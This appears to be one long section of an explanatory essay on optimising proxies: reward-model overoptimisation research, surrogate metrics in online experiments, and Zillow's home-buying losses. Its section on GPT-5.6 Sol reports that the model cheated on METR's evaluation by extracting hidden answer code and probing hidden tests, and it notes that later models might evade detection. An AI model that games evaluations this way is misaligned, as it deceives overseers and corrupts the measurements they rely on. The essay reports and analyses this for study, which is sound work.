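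Light tails are reassuring only if the discrepancy is also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the discrepancy is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, harder selection finds options of ever higher value. They also construct a case without independence, in which options of middling value have noisy scores while very good and very bad options have exact ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling options whose scores are too high by chance, and harder selection stops finding better options.

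Heavy-tailed error can also defeat the common precaution of penalising a language model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that, when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and get an arbitrarily high average score with no gain in true value. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output that the score greatly overrates. Training may not find this solution, and they think the model is more likely to move far from the original.

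Evidence from real scoring models is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues examined two open text-scoring models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated text looked close to normally distributed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. These results suggest that the error is light-tailed but do not prove it, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

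### Finding the peak by experiment

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised before its true performance drops. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, and then optimise a language model against its scores. Asking people to judge every stage of the experiment would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.

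They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model so that its answers score higher. They compared amounts of optimisation using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages it over the new model's answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

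With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

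Larger proxies held up better, with a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none. Despite the difference in size, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

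Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because it would only have slowed the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, as answers drifted away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues' tests of open models suggested light tails, so they think the error in such models probably depends on true value, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation. They also allow that the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

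One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. That last score is a reminder that the gold model was itself a proxy. The experiment measures the gap between the two models but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

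The fitted curves bend gradually, but a decline can also be abrupt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reinforcement learning agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and Gao and colleagues cite them as finding "phase transitions" in some settings, where the true reward drops sharply as agents become more capable. A curve fitted to the weaker agents would not have predicted the drop.

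### What later work confirms and revises

This work all used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, but overoptimisation still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

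Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the designers have $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses are candidates for any one prompt. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the expected gain is at most

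$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit reflects how far the model moves, and the second reflects how much anyone knows about the options. Once $K$ passes the second limit, moving the model further cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 9%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact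 formula. It had no human judges, so the doubt about Gao and colleagues' gold model also applies here.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true aim under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation where a few automated cars help regulate the flow, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. A system that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but stopped the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

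The other simulations had similar flaws. The proxy for managing a pandemic ignored the political cost of some decisions, and the proxy for controlling blood glucose gave priority to saving money on insulin. In each case the proxy and the true reward correlated under ordinary behaviour. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy optimised without limits | Proxy optimised close to ordinary behaviour |
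|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The last column overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it reports the best result across several kinds and strengths of limit, and finding that result required the true reward, which designers normally cannot see. But the first two columns show that optimising a sensible proxy without limits was worse than not optimising at all in every simulation.

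Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and true value under ordinary behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{score gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from ordinary behaviour. It is the average, over the new behaviour, of how many times more common each action has become, minus 1. In the earlier selection example, where $r$ is 0.71, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.11 for the best of 10 and nothing for the best of 100. The actual gains were 1.09 and 1.77. The guarantee is weak because it must hold for every proxy with the same correlation, including those that fail badly outside the familiar range. A correlation of 0.71 therefore does not, on its own, justify picking the best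 of even 100 options.

Theoretical work from 2026 gives even more reason for concern about very powerful optimisers. Aouad and colleagues cite *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimises an imperfect objective over a large set of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. The result is about a model and gives no date or threshold for real systems.

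### A current case: GPT-5.6 Sol

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy. A 2026 evaluation shows what a score can look like in that situation. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

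The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup.

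The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. More runs of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what counts as success. The cheating also affected the tasks that matter most for measuring a long horizon, and discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of those tasks. If the longest tasks take people a day, an estimate of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond any task in the test.

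METR judged the model using evidence other than the score. Other benchmark results and the long-run trend suggested that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. These findings warrant some caution because OpenAI supplied the benchmark results and had the right to approve METR's report. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

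The count of cheating attempts is a proxy too, since METR can count only the attempts it detects. METR suspects that prompts and task wording also affect the rate. If later models showed far less bad behaviour, METR would not simply be reassured, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in Bing's queries per session is similarly ambiguous.

### Three checks for a decision-maker

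Someone approving an optimised decision can start by finding out how many options it beat. The count should include discarded variants and candidates a learning algorithm compared internally, not only the finalists presented. They can then measure a sample of the options twice. If the errors in the two runs are independent and equally large, the correlation between the results estimates the share of a score that is real, at least when values and errors are roughly normal. In the selection example, the correlation would be 0.5, so a forecast gain of 4.58 should be reduced to 2.29.

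Repeating a run exposes only errors that change from one run to the next. If both runs fail to measure the loss of loyal customers, their results can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with one proxy and estimating its value with another whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors. For example, a team might choose a version of a search engine by clicks, then ask a sample of users whether they found what they wanted.

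It also matters how far the chosen option lies from the data that justified the proxy. KL divergence is one measure of this distance, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so a safe limit for one method does not apply to another. Small changes to individual decisions can also add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, a system that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The useful comparison is therefore between the situations the system ends up in and those in the past data. If nobody has observed both the proxy and the aim in the situations the system reaches, a strong correlation elsewhere is poor evidence that the proxy still tracks the aim.

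The last check is for the largest errors, and it requires a sample from the top of the ranking. In the example with 10,000 options and about ten faulty ones, an audit of 100 random options would miss every fault about 90% of the time. An audit of the 20 highest-scoring options would almost certainly catch them all. The auditors have to judge those options by some means other than the original score, because scoring them the same way again may well repeat the error.

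## Choosing a short-term measure of long-term value

Independent evidence about a decision is hardest to get when the outcome that matters is still months away. Suppose a website decides to show more advertisements. Revenue for a given amount of activity rises by 4% at once, but the advertisements annoy people, and activity shrinks by 1% a month. Relative to its old level, revenue in month $m$ is

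$$1.04 \times 0.99^{\,m-1}.$$

| Month | Revenue that month, against the old level | Running total, as a share of one month's old revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0% | +4.0% |
| 4 | +0.9% | +9.8% |
| 5 | −0.1% | +9.7% |
| 8 | −3.1% | +3.5% |
| 9 | −4.0% | −0.6% |
| 12 | −6.9% | −18.4% |

A two-week test falls within the first month and shows a gain of about 4%. Monthly revenue drops below its old level after four months. In month eight, the fourth month in a row below that level, the cumulative gain is still positive. By month nine, the site has earned less in total than it would have without the extra advertisements.

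The long-term effect on revenue depends on how far activity eventually falls. A fall of about 3.8% would cancel the gain. If activity levelled off at 3% below its old level, revenue would stay 0.9% higher, but if it levelled off at 5% below, revenue would stay 1.2% lower. These two cases may look the same on day 14, so the site needs a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that predicts the effect on a long-term outcome.

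### How often effects change sign

If early and late effects nearly always had the same sign, the early result would be an adequate surrogate for the late one. Most of the specialists who contributed to Sigerson and colleagues' summary think the two usually agree, and the main supporting statistic is the Netflix figure of 95% agreement.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect over 63 days, then compared the conclusion from that prediction with the measured 63-day result. No version predicted to be better was significantly harmful over the 63 days.

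The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. A rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have matched those results about 79% of the time. The launch figures are more informative. Of the versions that the two-week rule would have launched, 79% were also significant improvements at 63 days, but the rule found only 65% of all the versions that were significant improvements at 63 days.

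Zhang and colleagues argue that the short tests are still worth running. They calculate that a company would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements, while two-week tests could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. This assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

The comparison also favors short tests, because the 63-day outcome is an average over the whole period, including the first 14 days. A change that raised use by 1% for six weeks and then lowered it by 1% for three would count as an improvement of 0.33%, even though it was doing harm when the test ended. Two months is also too short to reveal the problem with the invented website, whose revenue is still up by about 3% in the second month. The comparison would have counted it as another case in which the short-term and long-term results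 agreed.

Companies do run longer experiments, but they do not choose them at random. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and reserve long comparisons for the changes they consider most important. Obviously bad changes stop early, so there is much less evidence about how harmful effects develop over time than about beneficial ones. Published work is biased in the opposite direction, towards reversals. Nobody has shown that the two biases cancel, and the description of reversals as "rare" is the judgement of experienced people, not a measured rate.

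Changes in the size of an effect over time are better documented than changes in its sign. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At YouTube, the effect of making home page recommendations more varied kept growing for more than four months. A team that weighed Pinterest's badges against the annoyance they caused might well have decided differently at 2.5% than at 7%, even though both effects are positive.

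Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues summarized put the half-life of some ranking effects on daily users at around a month, meaning half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If that half-life holds from the start, only 28% of the effect has appeared by day 14. An experiment needs about 13 times as many users to detect an effect that small as it would to detect the full effect with the same confidence.

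### Where reversals happen

An effect changes sign when a change has a quick effect and a slower, larger one in the opposite direction. Suppose the quick gain is $g$ and the slow loss grows towards $\ell$ with a half-life of 30 days. The effect on day $t$ is then

$$g - \ell\,(1 - 2^{-t/30}),$$

which is about $g - 0.28\,\ell$ on day 14. If the eventual loss is between 1 and 3.6 times the quick gain, the test shows an improvement on its last day and the change ends up doing harm.

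Content quality fits this description because a lurid headline gets clicks immediately, while readers' loss of trust takes longer to show. Facebook tested the effect with a *holdout*, which normally means a random group of users kept on an old version for a long time so that slow effects can be measured. Here, the group got a feed with fewer quality measures in the ranking formula. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Switching off the measures aimed at clickbait and at "adsfarm" pages had the biggest effect.

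Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from an internal Facebook document and the later one from a 2023 book, and they don't say how large the later fall was. The product could also have changed a good deal over two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long experiments compare a series of changes instead of a single fixed one, so the fall may not be due entirely to the measures that Facebook switched off at the start.

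YouTube made the opposite change and began to rank trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months watch time had risen above the holdout group's. A team that decided at three weeks on watch time alone would have cancelled the change. This is YouTube's own account, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a 2017 book, but Bing saw a similar reversal when it deliberately weakened its search results and visits rose for three days before falling.

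The same logic seems to apply to Facebook's cut in notifications, which reduced time spent at first but had increased it after a year. A related change at Instagram suggests one reason, which is that a model that picks notifications by how likely people are to click them will favour people who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram instead sent notifications only where they would make a real difference to what someone did. It sent far fewer than under the click model, and engagement did not decline.

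The other two areas are aggressive money-making in games, where raising revenue now can drive players away later, and some experiments on prices. At Airbnb, the time between a booking and the stay complicates these experiments. A host who holds out for a higher price may lose early bookings and make up for them only as the date approaches, so a short test can end before the host recovers the loss. Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months.

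Advertising is the best-studied slow effect. Google ran long experiments to measure how much people learn to ignore or notice advertisements. The effects followed a simple curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, though in mobile phone tests they were still growing after many weeks. At Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. On the invented website, a 2% fall in activity at two months would leave revenue 1.9% higher, but if the fall then doubled to 4%, revenue would be 0.2% lower.

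More advertising does not always do much harm, however. Facebook has kept advertisements out of the news feeds of a random group of users for nine years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave 53,083 users a financial incentive to say truthfully what giving up Facebook was worth to them. The answers did not differ significantly between users with and without advertisements. Several of the researchers work for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a study of current users may miss people whom the advertisements had driven away. Still, nine years should have been long enough for a large, slow effect to appear.

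### The early value of the outcome itself

The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the long-term outcome, such as two weeks of activity as a guide to a year's. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate*, and the specialists found it hard to beat. They mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which is an easier test than whether they predicted the size of the effect.

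A company can also scale the early result. If the long-term effect of its ranking changes is usually twice the two-week effect, it can double the two-week figure. Scaling can't correct an estimate that has the wrong sign. It could turn the website's 4% gain into 2% or 8%, but not into a loss.

Sometimes the outcome has no obvious early version. A two-week test cannot show how many people will be active at least once a month, and few people book two trips in that time. The specialists also distrust early readings for new products, for radical changes, and for revenue that a company can raise at the expense of engagement. The last case includes the invented website, whose two-week revenue is a bad guide to its later revenue. A small early fall in activity would at least show the direction of the long-term effect.

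A company in this position needs other signals. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had generally found that active behaviour matters more for keeping users than passive behaviour. For example, a long comment, a bookmark or a long time spent on a post matters more than a quick like. Their public example is YouTube, which in 2012 switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported fewer clicks in the short term but better retention in the long term.

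### Combining several early signals

Once there are several signals, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, let data on long-term outcomes set the weights. Their method needs two sets of records. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. In the other records, they know the short-term and long-term outcomes but not who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

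1. Use the second set to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term outcomes and from traits people already had.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment. Each person's prediction is their *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

With a simple linear model, we estimate the long-term effect by multiplying the effect on each short-term measure by its weight and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 higher for each extra point in reading, the estimated effect on graduation is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.3 = 2.6$ percentage points.

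The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Let $W$ be the treatment, $S$ the short-term outcomes, $X$ the earlier traits and $Y$ the long-term outcome.

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same $X$, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: once you know someone's $S$ and $X$, knowing $W$ tells you nothing more about $Y$.
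- *Comparability*: $S$ and $X$ predict $Y$ in the same way in both sets of records.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to believe for a product change. On the invented website, it fails if two people are equally active for the first fortnight but the one who saw more advertisements is more likely to leave. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the assumption by definition, because it keeps affecting people after the test. Comparability would fail if the older records came from a time when users had fewer alternatives. Analysts cannot detect either problem from the two sets of records, because neither set contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

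Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the long-term effect was already known. In the late 1980s, a Californian programme called GAIN helped people on welfare to find work, and researchers followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group, it raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from early data, using a model fitted to the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

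| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so early employment figures overestimated its long-term effect. After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the plain average was almost double it. The plain average took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of that result.

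In the first row, however, after one quarter, the index was much further from the truth than the plain average, yet its standard error was only 0.3 points. Anyone who took that standard error at face value would have been confident of an effect between roughly 0.5 and 1.7. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same danger on online platforms. The usual margins of error are calculated as if surrogacy and comparability hold, and don't account for the possibility that they fail.

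Nobody in Riverside could have known at the time that six quarters of data would be enough to predict long-term results and one would not. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library that records which early measures have matched long-term results for each kind of programme. A new job training scheme could then rely on six quarters of data because earlier schemes had shown that this works.

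Until such a library exists, a decision-maker can ask how wrong surrogacy would have to be to change the decision. Let $c$ be the largest difference in long-term outcome that the treatment could make between people with the same $S$ and $X$. If the other two assumptions hold, the true effect is within $c$ of the estimate. Suppose the website's index predicts a 3% rise in revenue, but annoyance that has not yet shown up could plausibly reduce it by 5%. With $c$ at 5%, the true effect could be anywhere between −2% and +8%, so the decision-maker can't tell from the index whether to launch. If nobody can put a limit on $c$ and the outcome itself has no limit, the data are compatible with any long-term effect.

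### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better long-term outcomes, yet makes the long-term outcome worse. This can happen when part of the treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate, as the annoyance does on the invented website. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains a less obvious way it can happen, even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate.

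Suppose a site has 800 casual users and 200 committed ones, and its records do not show which users are which. A new design leads each casual user to make one more visit a week and each committed user to make two fewer. Each extra weekly visit raises the chance that a user will still be using the site in a year by 1 percentage point for casual users and 5 percentage points for committed ones.

| | Casual users | Committed users | Total |
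|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly visits | +800 | −400 | +400 |
| Change in users remaining after a year | +8 | −20 | −12 |

Visits rise, but the site loses 12 users. This happens even though each user is more likely to stay if they visit more, and the design affects who stays only through visits. The site's records don't show which users are committed, so a model fitted to them would give all visits the same positive weight and predict a gain. With that information, the model could weight committed users' visits separately and correctly predict a loss.

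Statisticians call the unrecorded trait a *confounder* because it influences both the early measure and the later outcome. The methods that failed at Pandora assumed there were no such traits. Some newer methods, such as the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), try to correct for them but rely on other assumptions.

A biased index may still lead to good decisions. Two organisations told the workshop that, in experiments, effects on their indices correlated closely with long-term effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. By contrast, using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to treat did not detectably beat the existing approach. Sigerson and colleagues add that the study had little statistical power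 to compare targeting by the index with targeting by true revenue, so it could have missed a real difference.

### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can avoid most of this confounding. It can check whether changes that raised visits also raised retention, rather than whether people who visit more tend to stay. The specialists prefer surrogates learned this way, but few companies have enough suitable experiments. A surrogate with ten components needs at least ten long experiments, and many more to estimate the weights precisely.

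Noise can also create a false correlation between short-term and long-term effects. Suppose a company runs 50 tests in which both groups get the same product. In some of them, the "treated" group will happen to contain more heavy users, who are more active in both week one and month six. Across the 50 tests, the estimated short-term and long-term effects will correlate strongly, although every true effect is zero.

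One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. The halves have the same true effects, but their noise is independent. Larger experiments also help, if the company can spare the users.

The result applies only to similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking, and that it can go out of date as the notifications change. For the invented website, a few long experiments on advertising would therefore be more useful than hundreds on page design. Even one long advertising experiment would show whether a given surrogate had predicted the eventual loss.

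Netflix used past experiments to choose a short-term measure based on the decisions it would have led to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company's analysts took 123 tests of changes meant to increase engagement. For each candidate measure, they estimated the total gain in Netflix's main outcome if the company had launched the changes that measure favoured. The new measure did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This approach can favour a measure that predicts the size of effects badly, provided that it identifies the right changes to launch.

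### Blending a surrogate with the outcome

Sometimes a test does measure the real outcome, only not precisely enough. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the estimated effect on a proxy, $\hat P$, with the estimated effect on the "north star", the outcome that the company most wants to improve, $\hat Y$:

$$\hat Z = a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y.$$

For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

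$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the true effects vary and move together across past experiments, $\Gamma$ is how much each measure's true effect moves with the north star's, $\Omega$ is the noise from individual users, $n$ is the number of users in each group, and $z$ is the threshold for statistical significance. As $n$ grows, the noise term approaches zero and all the weight moves to the north star. In a small test, the noise term dominates and more precise measures get more weight.

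Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests in which clicks were the proxy for plays. About 60% of the versions tested significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays. Below roughly 2 million users per group, the best weighting used clicks alone. At 5 million, it gave plays 48% of the weight, and at 25 million, about 90%.

If a team relies on the proxy alone, larger tests can make its decisions worse. In Chou's simulations, as tests grew, a proxy-only rule approved more of the changes that had no effect on the north star, unless the proxy and north star were perfectly aligned. This happens because a larger test is more likely to detect an effect on the proxy, even when the change doesn't improve the north star. With Chou's settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the two metrics, the proxy-only rule approves about 28% of changes that have no effect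 on the north star when each group has 1,000 users, and about 45% when each has 20,000. A rule based on the north star approves 5% at both sizes.

Clicks were still a good proxy at Netflix, where a clicks-only rule earned more than a plays-only rule at every size in the data, and the blend did better than both. But Chou's method can only use what happens during the test. On day 14, the north star available for the invented website is two weeks of revenue, and giving it more weight in the blend would favour the extra advertisements more strongly.

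### When teams design for the surrogate

All these methods learn from changes that people made for other reasons. Once a team knows the surrogate, it can design changes to move that surrogate. Schultzberg, in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, describes how this happens at Spotify, where he is a data scientist. Someone who likes a song probably means to come back to it, so likes are an early sign of retention. A team that wants more likes can improve its recommendations, or it can enlarge and animate the like button. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% in an experiment while the long-term metric barely moved, but he gives no further details.

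This is the causal failure described in the previous section. Besides wasting effort, it may later leave people whom the button nudged into liking songs with a library full of music they do not want. Even real likes may stop helping at some point, for example once someone has hundreds. Schultzberg accepts that raising likes directly would work if likes themselves caused people to stay, but thinks companies can rarely establish that they do.

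One of the specialists gave Sigerson and colleagues a neater example. Suppose that in past experiments, engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up because a notification arrives that day, so it no longer predicts engagement on day 60. Day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, so it might not show even a temporary rise.

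The team has introduced a kind of treatment that was missing from the data used to build the surrogate index. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertisements. If the records come from informative advertisements, people who click are often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without that interest. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site to the index probably reduces the error, since people tricked by a headline tend to leave quickly. It does not remove the error, because a team can also find ways to keep people on a page.

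Bing's experimenters recommended customer lifetime value as a guide to choosing objectives, but it has the same weakness when a company has to predict it from short-term signals. If the model gives likes a large weight, a team can raise likes by 15%, see predicted lifetime value rise and believe it has created long-term value even if it hasn't. Schultzberg recommends showing teams what goes into the model and tracking each component separately, because a rise in only one of them is suspicious. The specialists preferred simple surrogates for a similar reason, since people need to see why a measure moved and often can't with an elaborate index.

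Schultzberg's main advice is to ask, before building a change, whether it is meant to improve the long-term outcome or only the short-term measure. People can answer this for a new button, but it is much harder for a learning system that has compared thousands of rankings by the likes they produce, because nobody intended any particular ranking. The remaining option is to compare the system's choices with the long-term outcome. Spotify often does this by keeping 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a test, which is long enough to measure retention at six weeks but not at a year.

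## Searching for failures the objective does not register

Comparing a system's choices with the long-term outcome, as Spotify does, reveals a fault only after the system has acted on it. A company that buys houses can own thousands before resale prices show that it overpaid. Tests for particular kinds of failure can give an earlier warning. The home-buying business of Zillow, an American property website, illustrates what such tests have to catch.

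### Zillow Offers

Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses from their owners. An owner asked for an offer online, and the company estimated what the house was worth, inspected it and named a price. If the owner accepted, Zillow made repairs and put the house up for sale. Software produced the valuations and pricing staff checked them. In early 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate, the automated valuation it publishes for homes across the country, as its opening offer on some homes.

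Every offer Zillow made relied on a forecast of the house's resale price. The company had to predict prices six months ahead or more, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. At that rate of sale, it would have needed more than six months to sell the surplus from that quarter alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), news broke on 17 October that Zillow had stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a labour shortage. By 1 November, the newspaper reported, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and the next day it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

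Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that the company filed with the American securities regulator for 2021, gives these figures for the segment that contained Zillow Offers:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Loss before tax | $320.3 million | $881.5 million |
| Loss as a share of the segment's revenue | 19% | 15% |
| Gross margin | 5% | −2% |

The 2021 loss includes $407.9 million of write-downs, which are cuts in the book value of homes that Zillow expected to sell for less than they had cost. It also includes about $71 million in restructuring costs, mainly for the closure. Press reports often give smaller totals. For example, Michigan Public reported that the programme lost $304 million in the third quarter, but that figure was only the write-down.

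Several measures improved as Zillow's home-buying business failed. Fortune (2022) reported that Zillow's total revenue rose from $3.3 billion to $8.1 billion, largely because of home sales. The business's loss shrank as a share of its revenue, and the loss per home sold fell from about $60,000 to $57,000. A manager who judged the business by growth or by losses relative to sales would have had little reason to stop it.

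### How an unbiased valuation overpays

A company can overpay for houses even if its valuations are right on average. Suppose its valuation errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%, and it offers each owner its estimate. Owners know what their homes are worth and sell only if the offer is at least that much.

Half of the owners sell, and they are the ones whose homes the company has overvalued. It overpays for those homes by 4.0% on average. Its offers on the other half are 4.0% too low, so the errors cancel out in a test on all homes, and the model looks unbiased. The cause is the same as when a team picks the best of many noisy scores, except that here the sellers do the picking. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

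If the company raises every offer by $b$ percentage points, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its errors, the average overpayment on the homes it buys is

$$b + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(b/\sigma)}{\Phi(b/\sigma)}.$$

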